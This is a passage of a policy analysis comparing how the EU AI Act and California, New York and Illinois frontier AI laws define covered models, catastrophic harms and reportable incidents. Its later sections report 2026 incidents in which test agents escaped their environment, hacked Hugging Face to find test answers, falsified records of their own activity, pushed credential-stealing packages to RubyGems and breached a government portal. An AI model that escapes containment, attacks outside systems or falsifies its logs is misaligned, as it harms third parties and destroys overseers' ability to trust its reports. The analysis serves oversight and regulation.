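The state laws exclude ESM3 more clearly. Its 1.07 × 10^24 operations are about 1% of the states' threshold. A protein model 100 times larger might still fall outside, because a frontier model must also be a foundation model, which requires a "broad data set" and "generality of output". This is odd because the first risk pathway in the state laws is help with weapons of mass destruction. If a frontier chatbot taught a novice to design a toxin with ESM3, the chatbot's developer might have to address that risk in its safety framework,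 but ESM3's developer would not.

### A cheap, capable model

Suppose a company uses distillation and better algorithms to train a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations, and the model matches the best in the world on benchmarks. It would still not be a frontier model under the state laws, and no state official could designate it as one.

In the EU, the model belongs in the systemic-risk class despite its low compute, but the Commission may not learn of it. Article 52 appears to require the provider to notify the Commission, but the guidelines currently list only two triggers for notification: passing the compute threshold, and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider could also deny that its model belongs in the class, perhaps because it leads in programming but not in biology. If the Commission designated the model, that would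 end the uncertainty, and the provider's duties would apply from the moment the Commission informed it.

The Commission can designate such models only if it notices them. It has some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission would easily notice a popular model, but it might overlook one that has few users and is unusually good at writing malware until someone misused it.

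### Models used only inside the company

The state laws cover models that a company never releases more broadly than the EU's AI Act does. The Act imposes duties on providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

The Commission interprets "placed on the market" to include some internal use. A model counts if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans in France would be a provider, but an AI company that used a model only to help design the next one probably would not. If the company also used the model to write code for its public chatbot, the answer might depend on whether its engineers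 could reasonably have done the work without it.

If the company plans to release the model in the EU, however, it can't treat months of internal use before the release as exempt. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and it expects providers to assess systemic risks throughout.

In the states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, whether or not it plans to sell the model. Large frontier developers must address internal use in their frameworks, including the danger that a model evades oversight, and must send the state regular summaries, usually every three months. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)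 describes a similar duty to send summaries in Illinois.

New York's act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that trained and used a model entirely in Texas could stay outside the act until it deployed or operated the model in New York. This limit matters little once a company offers its model to the public, because Mondaq interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

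A restricted release, like that of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, falls between internal use and a public launch. Under the state laws, a company "deploys" a model when it gives even a few customers access, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that deploys a model this way would have to issue a transparency report. In the EU, coverage would depend on whether the company supplied the model to anyone there or used it to serve people there.

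In Britain, the Seoul commitments also cover unreleased models, but outsiders would have little chance of knowing whether a company had kept its promises about those models.

### Who can change the thresholds?

The Commission can cover a single model by designating it, or change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act. It can revise its guidelines without new legislation, so it could quickly change the one-third rule or the emphasis on language that counts against covering ESM3.

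The states' 10^26 threshold is in their statutes, so changing it would normally take new legislation. The California Department of Technology must make annual recommendations on the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual reports from 2028, but its power to make rules probably does not let it replace a number the legislature chose.

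Legislation gives developers more certainty when they plan training runs months ahead. But as training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude those models but also miss more of the capable ones that are cheap to train. The Commission could raise its threshold and still designate a dangerous model below it, whereas the states would first need to give themselves the power to do so.

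## Which harms count in one place but not another?

A harm can count under one law but not another, even when both laws cover the model that causes it. The table applies the EU and state definitions to five invented scenarios. In each, the model is above both compute thresholds, its developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the figures are the worst outcome the developer can reasonably foresee. No court has interpreted these definitions, so every result is an interpretation of the text, and "probably" marks the results most open to dispute.

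| Scenario | Catastrophic risk in the three states? | Systemic risk in the EU? | What decides the state result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with expert-level help from the model, 40 people killed or injured | No, unless property damage exceeds $1 billion | Yes | Casualty threshold |
| The same attack, 60 people killed or injured | Yes, if more than 50 die or suffer serious injuries | Yes | Casualty threshold |
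| Five separate thefts of $300 million each, run by the model alone | Probably not | Yes if the model hacks its victims, otherwise probably | Single-incident rule |
| Large-scale manipulation of an election | No | Yes | No listed pathway, and no physical or property harm |
| Long power cut after a cyberattack by the model alone, with few deaths and little property damage | Probably not | Yes | Lost business probably isn't property damage |

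In the UK, none of these scenarios would meet a legal definition, because no statute contains one.

A "yes" in the EU column means the developer must assess the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. Most of these answers come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. Signatories must assess the risks from biological weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, regardless of how many victims they expect. A developer that has not signed would have to apply Article 3(65) directly and could dispute more of the answers, especially the one on the election.

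### Forty casualties or sixty

In the two biological scenarios, the attackers get the same help from the same model, and only the number of victims differs. The states' threshold counts deaths and serious injuries. If 15 of the 60 victims needed only an afternoon in hospital, the total would probably be 45, and the larger attack would also fall below the threshold. The smaller attack could still qualify through property damage, for instance if contamination made $1 billion worth of buildings unusable.

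The threshold matters less before an attack than after one. A model that can help someone poison 60 people can usually help them poison 40, so the developer has to test for much the same ability in either case. After an attack, whether the developer must report it as harm from a catastrophic risk could depend on the number of victims.

Loose summaries of the state laws can reverse these results. CSIS gives the threshold as more than 50–100 deaths "and" more than $1 billion in damages, where the statutes say "or". On CSIS's wording, the attack with 60 casualties would not count unless it also caused more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the harm threshold and the three risk pathways as alternatives, but the statutes require both harm above the threshold and a listed pathway. If they were alternatives, the smaller biological attack, the thefts and the power cut would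 all count.

### Five thefts or one incident

The five thefts cost $1.5 billion in total, but none cost more than $1 billion. They would count as a catastrophic risk only if a court treated them as "a single incident".

The bill's history counts against that. The July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), included the words "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later deleted them, and courts often infer from such a deletion that the legislature meant to exclude what the words covered. But the Californian text that AGORA reproduces requires courts to interpret the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes.

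Whether the harms count as one incident would also depend on the facts. A judge might see one incident if the model exploited a single software flaw at five banks over a weekend, but that view would be much harder to argue if it used five different methods over a year. Insurers and the leaseholders of the World Trade Center disputed the meaning of a similar word, "occurrence", after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Juries in New York found that the two plane strikes were one occurrence under some insurance policies and two under others, depending on the wording.

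There is good reason for the single-incident rule, because it helps separate rare disasters from common crime. Without it, ordinary fraud could turn almost any popular model into a catastrophic risk. If AI agents cheated a million people out of $1,100 each, for example, the total would be $1.1 billion. But the rule also excludes a planned series of very large thefts, which is much closer to what legislators were worried about. The July wording would have covered the series, though it might have covered some of the small frauds too.

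Under the rule, the harm must arise from a single incident, but it need not all happen at once. If one person released a contagious pathogen on one day, the release could meet the threshold even if the sixtieth victim fell ill six weeks later. Attacks on two stations with 30 victims each would be harder to classify. A court would probably treat them as one incident if the same group struck both on the same morning.

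The EU's definition has no single-incident rule. Under the Code, one sign of systemic risk is that a danger grows with the model's reach or can set off chain reactions. If the model stole the money by hacking, the developer would have to assess the danger as cyber offence. If it tricked finance staff into making transfers, the danger might count as harmful manipulation, or the developer could consider it under "economic security", one of the Code's examples of what to look for.

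Hacker and colleagues distinguish harms that simply add up from collective harms, in which an institution or a whole system stops working properly. Five thefts would be harms that add up, but they would cause a collective harm if they made people lose confidence in the banks. Much of the research on systemic risk is about collective harm, but Article 3(65) does not require it. A large enough total of separate harms could have a "significant impact on the Union market" without any institution or system collapsing.

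### Elections and power cuts

The election scenario falls outside the states' definition for two reasons. Persuading voters is not a listed pathway, and a distorted result is neither a casualty nor a loss of property. Even if riots after the election killed 60 people, the scenario would still not qualify because it involves no listed pathway.

In the EU, the scenario falls under harmful manipulation, and the Code's description of that risk mentions damage to democratic processes. The developer must therefore assess the danger, though it has a lot of freedom to decide how serious the danger is.

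The power cut involves a listed pathway, because the model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight. The harm is harder to measure. If two million households each threw away $150 worth of spoiled food, the $300 million would count as loss of property. A factory's lost sales might be much larger, but American courts usually distinguish lost profits from damage to property. The states' definition includes intangible property, however, so a lawyer could argue that it covers lost contracts. The July version of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which would have made that argument easier.

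The Code treats attacks on critical infrastructure as part of cyber offence, regardless of property damage. If the grid operator's own AI system had caused the power cut by mistake, the developer would have to consider the danger as a risk to critical infrastructure, but could still conclude that it was not specific to the most advanced models. Under the state laws, a mistake by a model that stayed under control would probably not involve any pathway.

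The EU's list of harms to consider is much longer than these examples. It includes public mental health, privacy, the environment, the concentration of power and "non-human welfare". A developer can drop any of these harms that lack the essential features of systemic risk.

### Human misuse and autonomous conduct

The state definition is inconsistent because it counts a model's help to people who misuse it under the weapons pathway, but not under the pathway for cyberattacks and other crimes. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk by teaching a terrorist to make a nerve agent, but not by teaching the terrorist to shut down a hospital network.

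The same gap exists for conventional weapons. If a model could help a group design a bomb that killed 200 people, the developer would have no duty to address this danger as a catastrophic risk, because the bomb would not be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and the group, rather than the model, would have committed the murders.

California's legislators may not have intended such a narrow result. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a source of catastrophic risk, without limiting it to models that act alone. A regulator could cite this passage, but a general finding is unlikely to outweigh the specific words "no meaningful human oversight".

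One argument for the distinction is that the police can prosecute a person who directs an attack under existing criminal law, whereas no existing offence fits a model that acts alone. But prosecution comes after the attack and doesn't make the developer look for the danger beforehand. The EU's definition of cyber offence doesn't leave this gap, because it covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to carry out attacks. It is less clear whether the EU's Code covers the bomb. The bomb is not one of the specified risks, but the Code lists the ability to help people acquire other weapons as a possible source of systemic risk.

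### How much must the model contribute?

Under the state definition, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the listed things, and the developer's work on the model, or its release, must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Suppose the model gave the attackers in the 60-casualty scenario expert advice on making the toxin, but one of them was a trained chemist who already knew how. The incident would meet the first requirement, but the contribution might not be material.

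None of the three acts defines "materially". In ordinary injury cases, California courts ask whether someone's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. If they read SB 53 the same way, a fairly small contribution would count as material, such as pointing out an error that would have ruined the toxin.

The version of New York's act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a stricter test, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer could have argued that a terrorist attack was possible but not probable. The amended act dropped that test. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. California's act has no such clause.

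That clause probably matters little under the act itself, because the act's main penalties are for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. A developer that failed to report a biological attack could not avoid a penalty merely because terrorists carried it out, since the model might still have made a material contribution. The clause is more likely to help a developer if victims sue under other laws.

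The EU's test is more explicitly comparative. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the Code's test is whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do. For other dangers, Hacker and colleagues conclude that the risk must be significantly higher than with less advanced models. The US states compare the information a model provides only with public sources other than foundation models.

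This can make the states' definition wider than the EU's. If any chatbot from 2024 could give the same dangerous instructions, but no website or textbook did, the states' exclusion for public information would not apply. Under the EU's general definition, however, the developer could argue that the danger was not specific to advanced models. A signatory to the Code would still have to assess the risk from biological weapons, because the Code requires it.

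### How likely must the harm be?

The states' definition covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". "Foreseeable" probably means that a reasonable developer could anticipate the kind of harm involved. That should be easy to show for biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, since California's legislators named all three in the act's findings.

"Material" is harder to interpret. It could mean only that the harm is likely enough, or it could require weighing the likelihood against the size of the harm. The US Supreme Court weighed both in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about when merger talks are material to investors. SB 53's findings also suggest weighing both, since they call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". On that reading, a very small chance of an enormous disaster could be material.

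A short calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Imagine that a developer makes these estimates for its model:

| Danger | Chance per year | Deaths and serious injuries | Expected casualties per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin attack on a train | 1 in 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Toxin attack on a station | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 |
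| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |

The train attack causes about 67 times as much expected harm as the station attack. Yet it falls below the states' casualty threshold, while the station attack is above it. Whether the other two dangers count depends on what the developer means by "material":

- If it ignores anything with less than a 1 in 100 chance per year, neither counts.
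- If it sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, only the station attack counts.
- If it asks whether a danger would cause at least one expected casualty per year, only the pandemic counts.

The definition doesn't rule out any of these approaches, and SB 53 does not require a developer to publish the probability it chooses. The acts also don't specify the period over which to measure that probability. A danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year has about a 1 in 100 chance over ten years, so a developer could put the same danger above or below its limit by choosing a different period.

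The casualty figures are uncertain too. Suppose 40 is only the most likely number of casualties in the train attack, and there is a one in four chance that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The chance of exceeding the threshold would then be 2.5% per year, which many people would call material. The train attack would now count as a catastrophic risk, even though the developer's best guess is still 40 casualties. The distinction between an attack with 40 casualties and one with 60 is therefore much clearer after the attack than before it.

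Expected harm is also an imperfect measure, because nobody has good data on the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic. An estimate of one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so a developer that reported expected harm to two decimal places would make it look more precise than it is.

The Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate both the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It also refers to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. Developers still choose how much risk to accept, but the AI Office can see more of their reasoning.

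### The case for numbers and against them

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that frontier laws should deal only with exceptional dangers. She would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI, such as Colorado's rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, she says, the frontier category could become a "catch-all". She also warns that covering models that pose no catastrophic risk would impose a "compliance tax" on their developers.

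This argument works well for a biased hiring tool, but not for the election or the power cut, which the laws Maldonado lists were not designed to prevent. It also supports keeping the list of harms narrow more than it supports any particular number. She does not defend the figure of 50 people, and she criticises another fixed number, the compute threshold, for failing to keep pace with technology.

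Numerical thresholds make a law more predictable after an incident, because investigators can count casualties and estimate losses. They also leave an important political choice to elected legislators. Hacker and colleagues report that another scholar, Palumbo, raises constitutional concerns about how much political discretion the EU's vague wording gives, and to whom. Financial regulators of systemic risk, by contrast, have had fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators.

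Any cut-off for the number of people harmed is arbitrary, but it can still be useful, as speed limits and voting ages are. Nothing about a disaster changes when the fifty-first person is hurt, and California's move from 100 people to 50 within two months suggests that the number came from bargaining rather than calculation. Whether the number measures the right thing matters more than whether it is arbitrary.

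Hacker and colleagues identify four features of systemic risk: the scale of the damage, collective harm, irreversibility, and complex connections that let a failure spread. A casualty figure measures only scale, and the single-incident rule restricts it to deaths from one event. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed one patient a week, 52 people would die in a year, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. The states' definition would also exclude these deaths because none of its listed pathways covers them. Adding a pathway would not change the result as long as each death remained a separate incident.

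### The case for open wording and against it

The EU's wording can in principle cover the 52 patients, because Article 3(65) includes public health among its harms. The developer would still have to consider whether the danger was specific to advanced models. Open wording can also cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The Code's recitals make this argument, calling for the Code to be interpreted according to its purpose so that it remains "future-proof" as AI develops.

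The drawback is that the developer initially decides what the words mean in each case. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that the draft left providers a "significant margin" to decide whether the threshold for election manipulation had been met. The final Code is open to the same objection because it refers to "significantly enhancing" a model's powers of persuasion without specifying how large an increase is significant.

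Several of the scholars Hacker and colleagues survey doubt that more guidance would settle such questions. Griffin argues that turning broad, value-laden concepts into specific measures involves political choices and power struggles among regulators, companies, civil society and experts. Other critics warn that such duties could make risks seem under control while it remains uncertain which risks count.

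The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also wanted more clarity, and asked the Commission to issue enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. That would make the wording more predictable but remove some of the breadth that its supporters value. For example, the 52 patients might no longer count if older chatbots gave equally bad advice.

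Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whom Hacker and colleagues also discuss, describe a "convergence problem" in which experts from different fields can model the same systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways. For the election, a computer scientist might test how persuasive the model is in conversation, while a political scientist might estimate how many votes it could change. A model could be very persuasive in tests and still change few votes, because most people never discuss politics with it. The AI Office could reject a careless version of either assessment, but if both were careful and reached opposite conclusions, Article 3(65) would give it no basis for choosing between them.

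## How do the definitions apply to real incidents?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests. No deaths are known, and no known loss came close to $1 billion. Whether the companies had to tell a regulator depended on how the EU defines a "serious incident" and how the US states define a "critical safety incident".

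### Two lists of reportable events

Article 3(49) of the AI Act calls an incident serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

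Legislators wrote this list for AI systems, the finished products that people use. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, they added the rules on general-purpose models and reused the definition without adapting it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the definition fits models badly. In the rules for AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects. If it means the same for models, a model could steal a company's trade secrets without causing any of the listed harms.

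The European Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which also treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The guidelines give the examples of cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has a similar provision. The duty to report the $300 million attack on the payments company probably depends on this addition, because stolen money may not be "property" in the narrow, physical sense.

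California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

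The threshold of more than 50 people applies only to harm from a catastrophic risk. If a developer lost control of its model and one person broke an arm as a result, the developer would have to report the incident. But if a model stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft unless the model had also deceived the developer.

### The deadlines

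The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code of Practice sets its signatories specific deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. California's deadlines come from SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service.

| Where | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Code) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
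| EU (Code) | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU (Code) | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU (Code) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
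| New York, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. California's 24-hour rule covers only physical danger, so a developer that discovered a model about to steal another $2 billion would still have 15 days.

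### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing high-risk work, to measure their full ability. The models left the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

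LawAI reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, and that some falsified the records of their own activity. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the models, data and software packages its other customers relied on were unaffected.

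OpenAI told the Commission about the incident before making it public, and a Commission spokesman confirmed the notification on 23 July. By 29 July, according to Mediafax's *Hacking fără precedent*, OpenAI had also disclosed that the models had entered four other platforms and used one to prepare the attack.

The next day Anthropic announced that it had checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three similar cases, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic, too, had told the Commission before the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

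### Did the AI Act require OpenAI's report?

Read literally, Article 3(49) probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI finds no public sign of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining criterion is harm to property, and the attack caused no physical damage. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required the report.

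The case for a duty to report therefore starts with the Commission's addition of serious cybersecurity breaches. That addition doesn't bind companies or courts, but LawAI gives it considerable weight because only the Commission enforces these rules and the Court of Justice interprets EU law by its purpose and context as well as its wording. The AI Office can't supervise dangers it doesn't know about, so a definition that left out most cyberattacks would defeat the purpose of reporting.

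Even then, the guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model". If that means only attacks on the model, it would exclude the July incident, in which the model was the attacker. LawAI replies that the word "self-exfiltration" already implies that a model can act. The Code also requires a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious breach. Neither document defines "serious", but an attack by 700 agents, some of which falsified their records, would probably count as serious.

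The hardest step is showing that the Act covered the models at all. It generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. OpenAI publicly released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident began but before the models broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's part was enough to create a duty to report, and that the report also had to cover the internal model because it would otherwise have left out the model mainly responsible.

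Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Legal experts doubt that it does, according to Hardwareluxx's report on the Euronews story. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market.

The broad reading is a persuasive account of the rules' purpose but a weaker basis for a fine, because a company could argue that it had no fair warning of a duty that appears only in non-binding documents. By signing the Code, however, OpenAI had accepted the wider wording as its way of showing compliance, so it would have had trouble defending silence.

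The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests because the AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which also relays Euronews reporting. The Commission had not found any breach of the Act by then.

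### Did California require one?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. Two of its four categories clearly did not apply, because they require death or bodily injury.

The incident comes closer to fitting the category for catastrophic risk. SB 53's listed risk pathways include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the known damage was far below $1 billion. The developer would have had to report the incident only under the looser reading of SB 53, in which a catastrophic risk can "materialise" even if it does less harm than it might have. That reading is the less natural one, and LawAI doesn't adopt it.

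A regulator would have the best argument under the deception category. Agents that falsify records of their own activity are using a deceptive technique against the developer's staff. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, because it was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

The regulator would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could argue that several hundred agents jointly attacking a company is the kind of evidence the legislature had in mind. OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately removed the safeguards, so the incident was weak evidence of the risk from the product it sells. SB 53 gives no method for choosing between these arguments, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

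SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not show whether the internal model passed that threshold. If neither model did, none of the four categories could apply.

California therefore probably did not require a report. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI sent one anyway, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. The public receives only anonymised totals once a year. Developers and the public can submit reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

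The state had other legal tools. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### RubyGems and the Medicare portal

Two earlier incidents came to light later, and OpenAI had not publicly disclosed either when it happened. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials, according to LawAI. Independent security researchers revealed the incident on 11 September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

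A Commission spokesman then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

Under the EU rules, how the RubyGems incident is classified may depend on whether the packages stole any credentials. If they stole none, there may have been no "breach", only a near miss, and neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly cover near misses. If they did steal some, the Commission's wider reading probably applies. The Code's deadlines apply even if a signatory only reasonably suspects that its model led to a breach. Nothing made public about the incident fits any of California's four categories.

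In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it reported this breach to the AI Office.

The agent did gain access to the Medicare portal, so this was more than an attempt. Article 3(49) does not specify where the harm must occur, and a breach of a government health portal could well count as serious. But the breach does not clearly match any of the harms the article lists. A brief intrusion with minor effects is not an "irreversible disruption" of infrastructure, and EU fundamental rights law may not protect the Australians concerned. OpenAI could also argue that the model was not on the EU market.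 California's definition probably again does not apply, because there were no injuries or enormous damage.

| Incident | Article 3(49) read literally | Commission's wider reading | California | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Probably not reportable | Uncertain | Probably not reportable | No formal report by 18 September |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable if the Act covered the model | Probably not reportable | OpenAI has not said |
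| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable | Notification by 23 July |

On a literal reading, the EU's definition does little better than California's. The EU's advantage is that the Commission could widen its reading through guidelines, while California would have to amend its statute. LawAI warns that this advantage depends partly on luck, because another company might have read the definition narrowly and reported nothing.

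LawAI wants the AI Office to revise its guidelines so that they clearly cover attacks by models, and near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It also wants reporting to cover the Code's other specified risks, such as loss of control. To encourage openness, the Commission could promise to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. This would be a mild version of the protection from sanctions that aviation gives to people who report mistakes.

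### How LawAI would change SB 53

LawAI's main criticism of SB 53 is that three of its four incident categories apply only after harm has occurred, while the fourth requires a judgement about catastrophic risk that a developer "cannot make with confidence". If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer might not have to tell the state, because nobody had yet been injured.

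SB 53 also requires little detail in incident reports. A developer only has to give a "short and plain" description of the incident and state when it happened, why it is reportable and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's Code asks for much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation, or warn other developers that they have the same weakness.

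LawAI proposes making four kinds of event reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or copying of, unreleased model weights
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to through one of the risk pathways or through automated AI research. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation.

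These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack without any argument about whether catastrophic risk had increased. When deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, a company with poor monitoring has fewer to meet. LawAI would reduce that advantage by requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

It also proposes letting officials follow up on reports by compelling records and testimony, examining systems with outside experts and publishing their findings. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years. They would file quarterly risk reports instead of the current summaries of internal use, and send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level last reported. The office could also send confidential warnings to other developers.

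The obvious objection is that the state would receive too many reports. Break-ins at outside organisations seem rare enough to report individually, since Anthropic found three such cases in more than 140,000 test runs. Getting around a developer's controls could be far more common, because an agent that edits a file it should have left alone might count. Developers also run tests that invite models to escape, and LawAI's proposed category doesn't repeat SB 53's exception for such tests, so a company that tested more would have more to report.

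The objection is a reason to draft the category carefully rather than to keep the present definition. The legislature could require immediate reports when a model reaches an outside system, and periodic totals for minor violations inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says that how California sorts incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape how it manages risk for years. The report also says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

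LawAI also proposes requiring developers to report near misses and anything else they consider materially relevant to public safety, public health or national security. This proposal is harder to defend. LawAI argues that it creates little legal uncertainty, because a company knows what it believes. But a regulator would have to prove what the company believed, which might be possible only with internal emails or a whistleblower.

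### California's response

Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as those that large developers had recently reported. The agency also had to consider independent verification of safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the kill switch was a reversal for Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar requirement.

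The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control. This would remove SB 53's injury requirement for this category and would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack.

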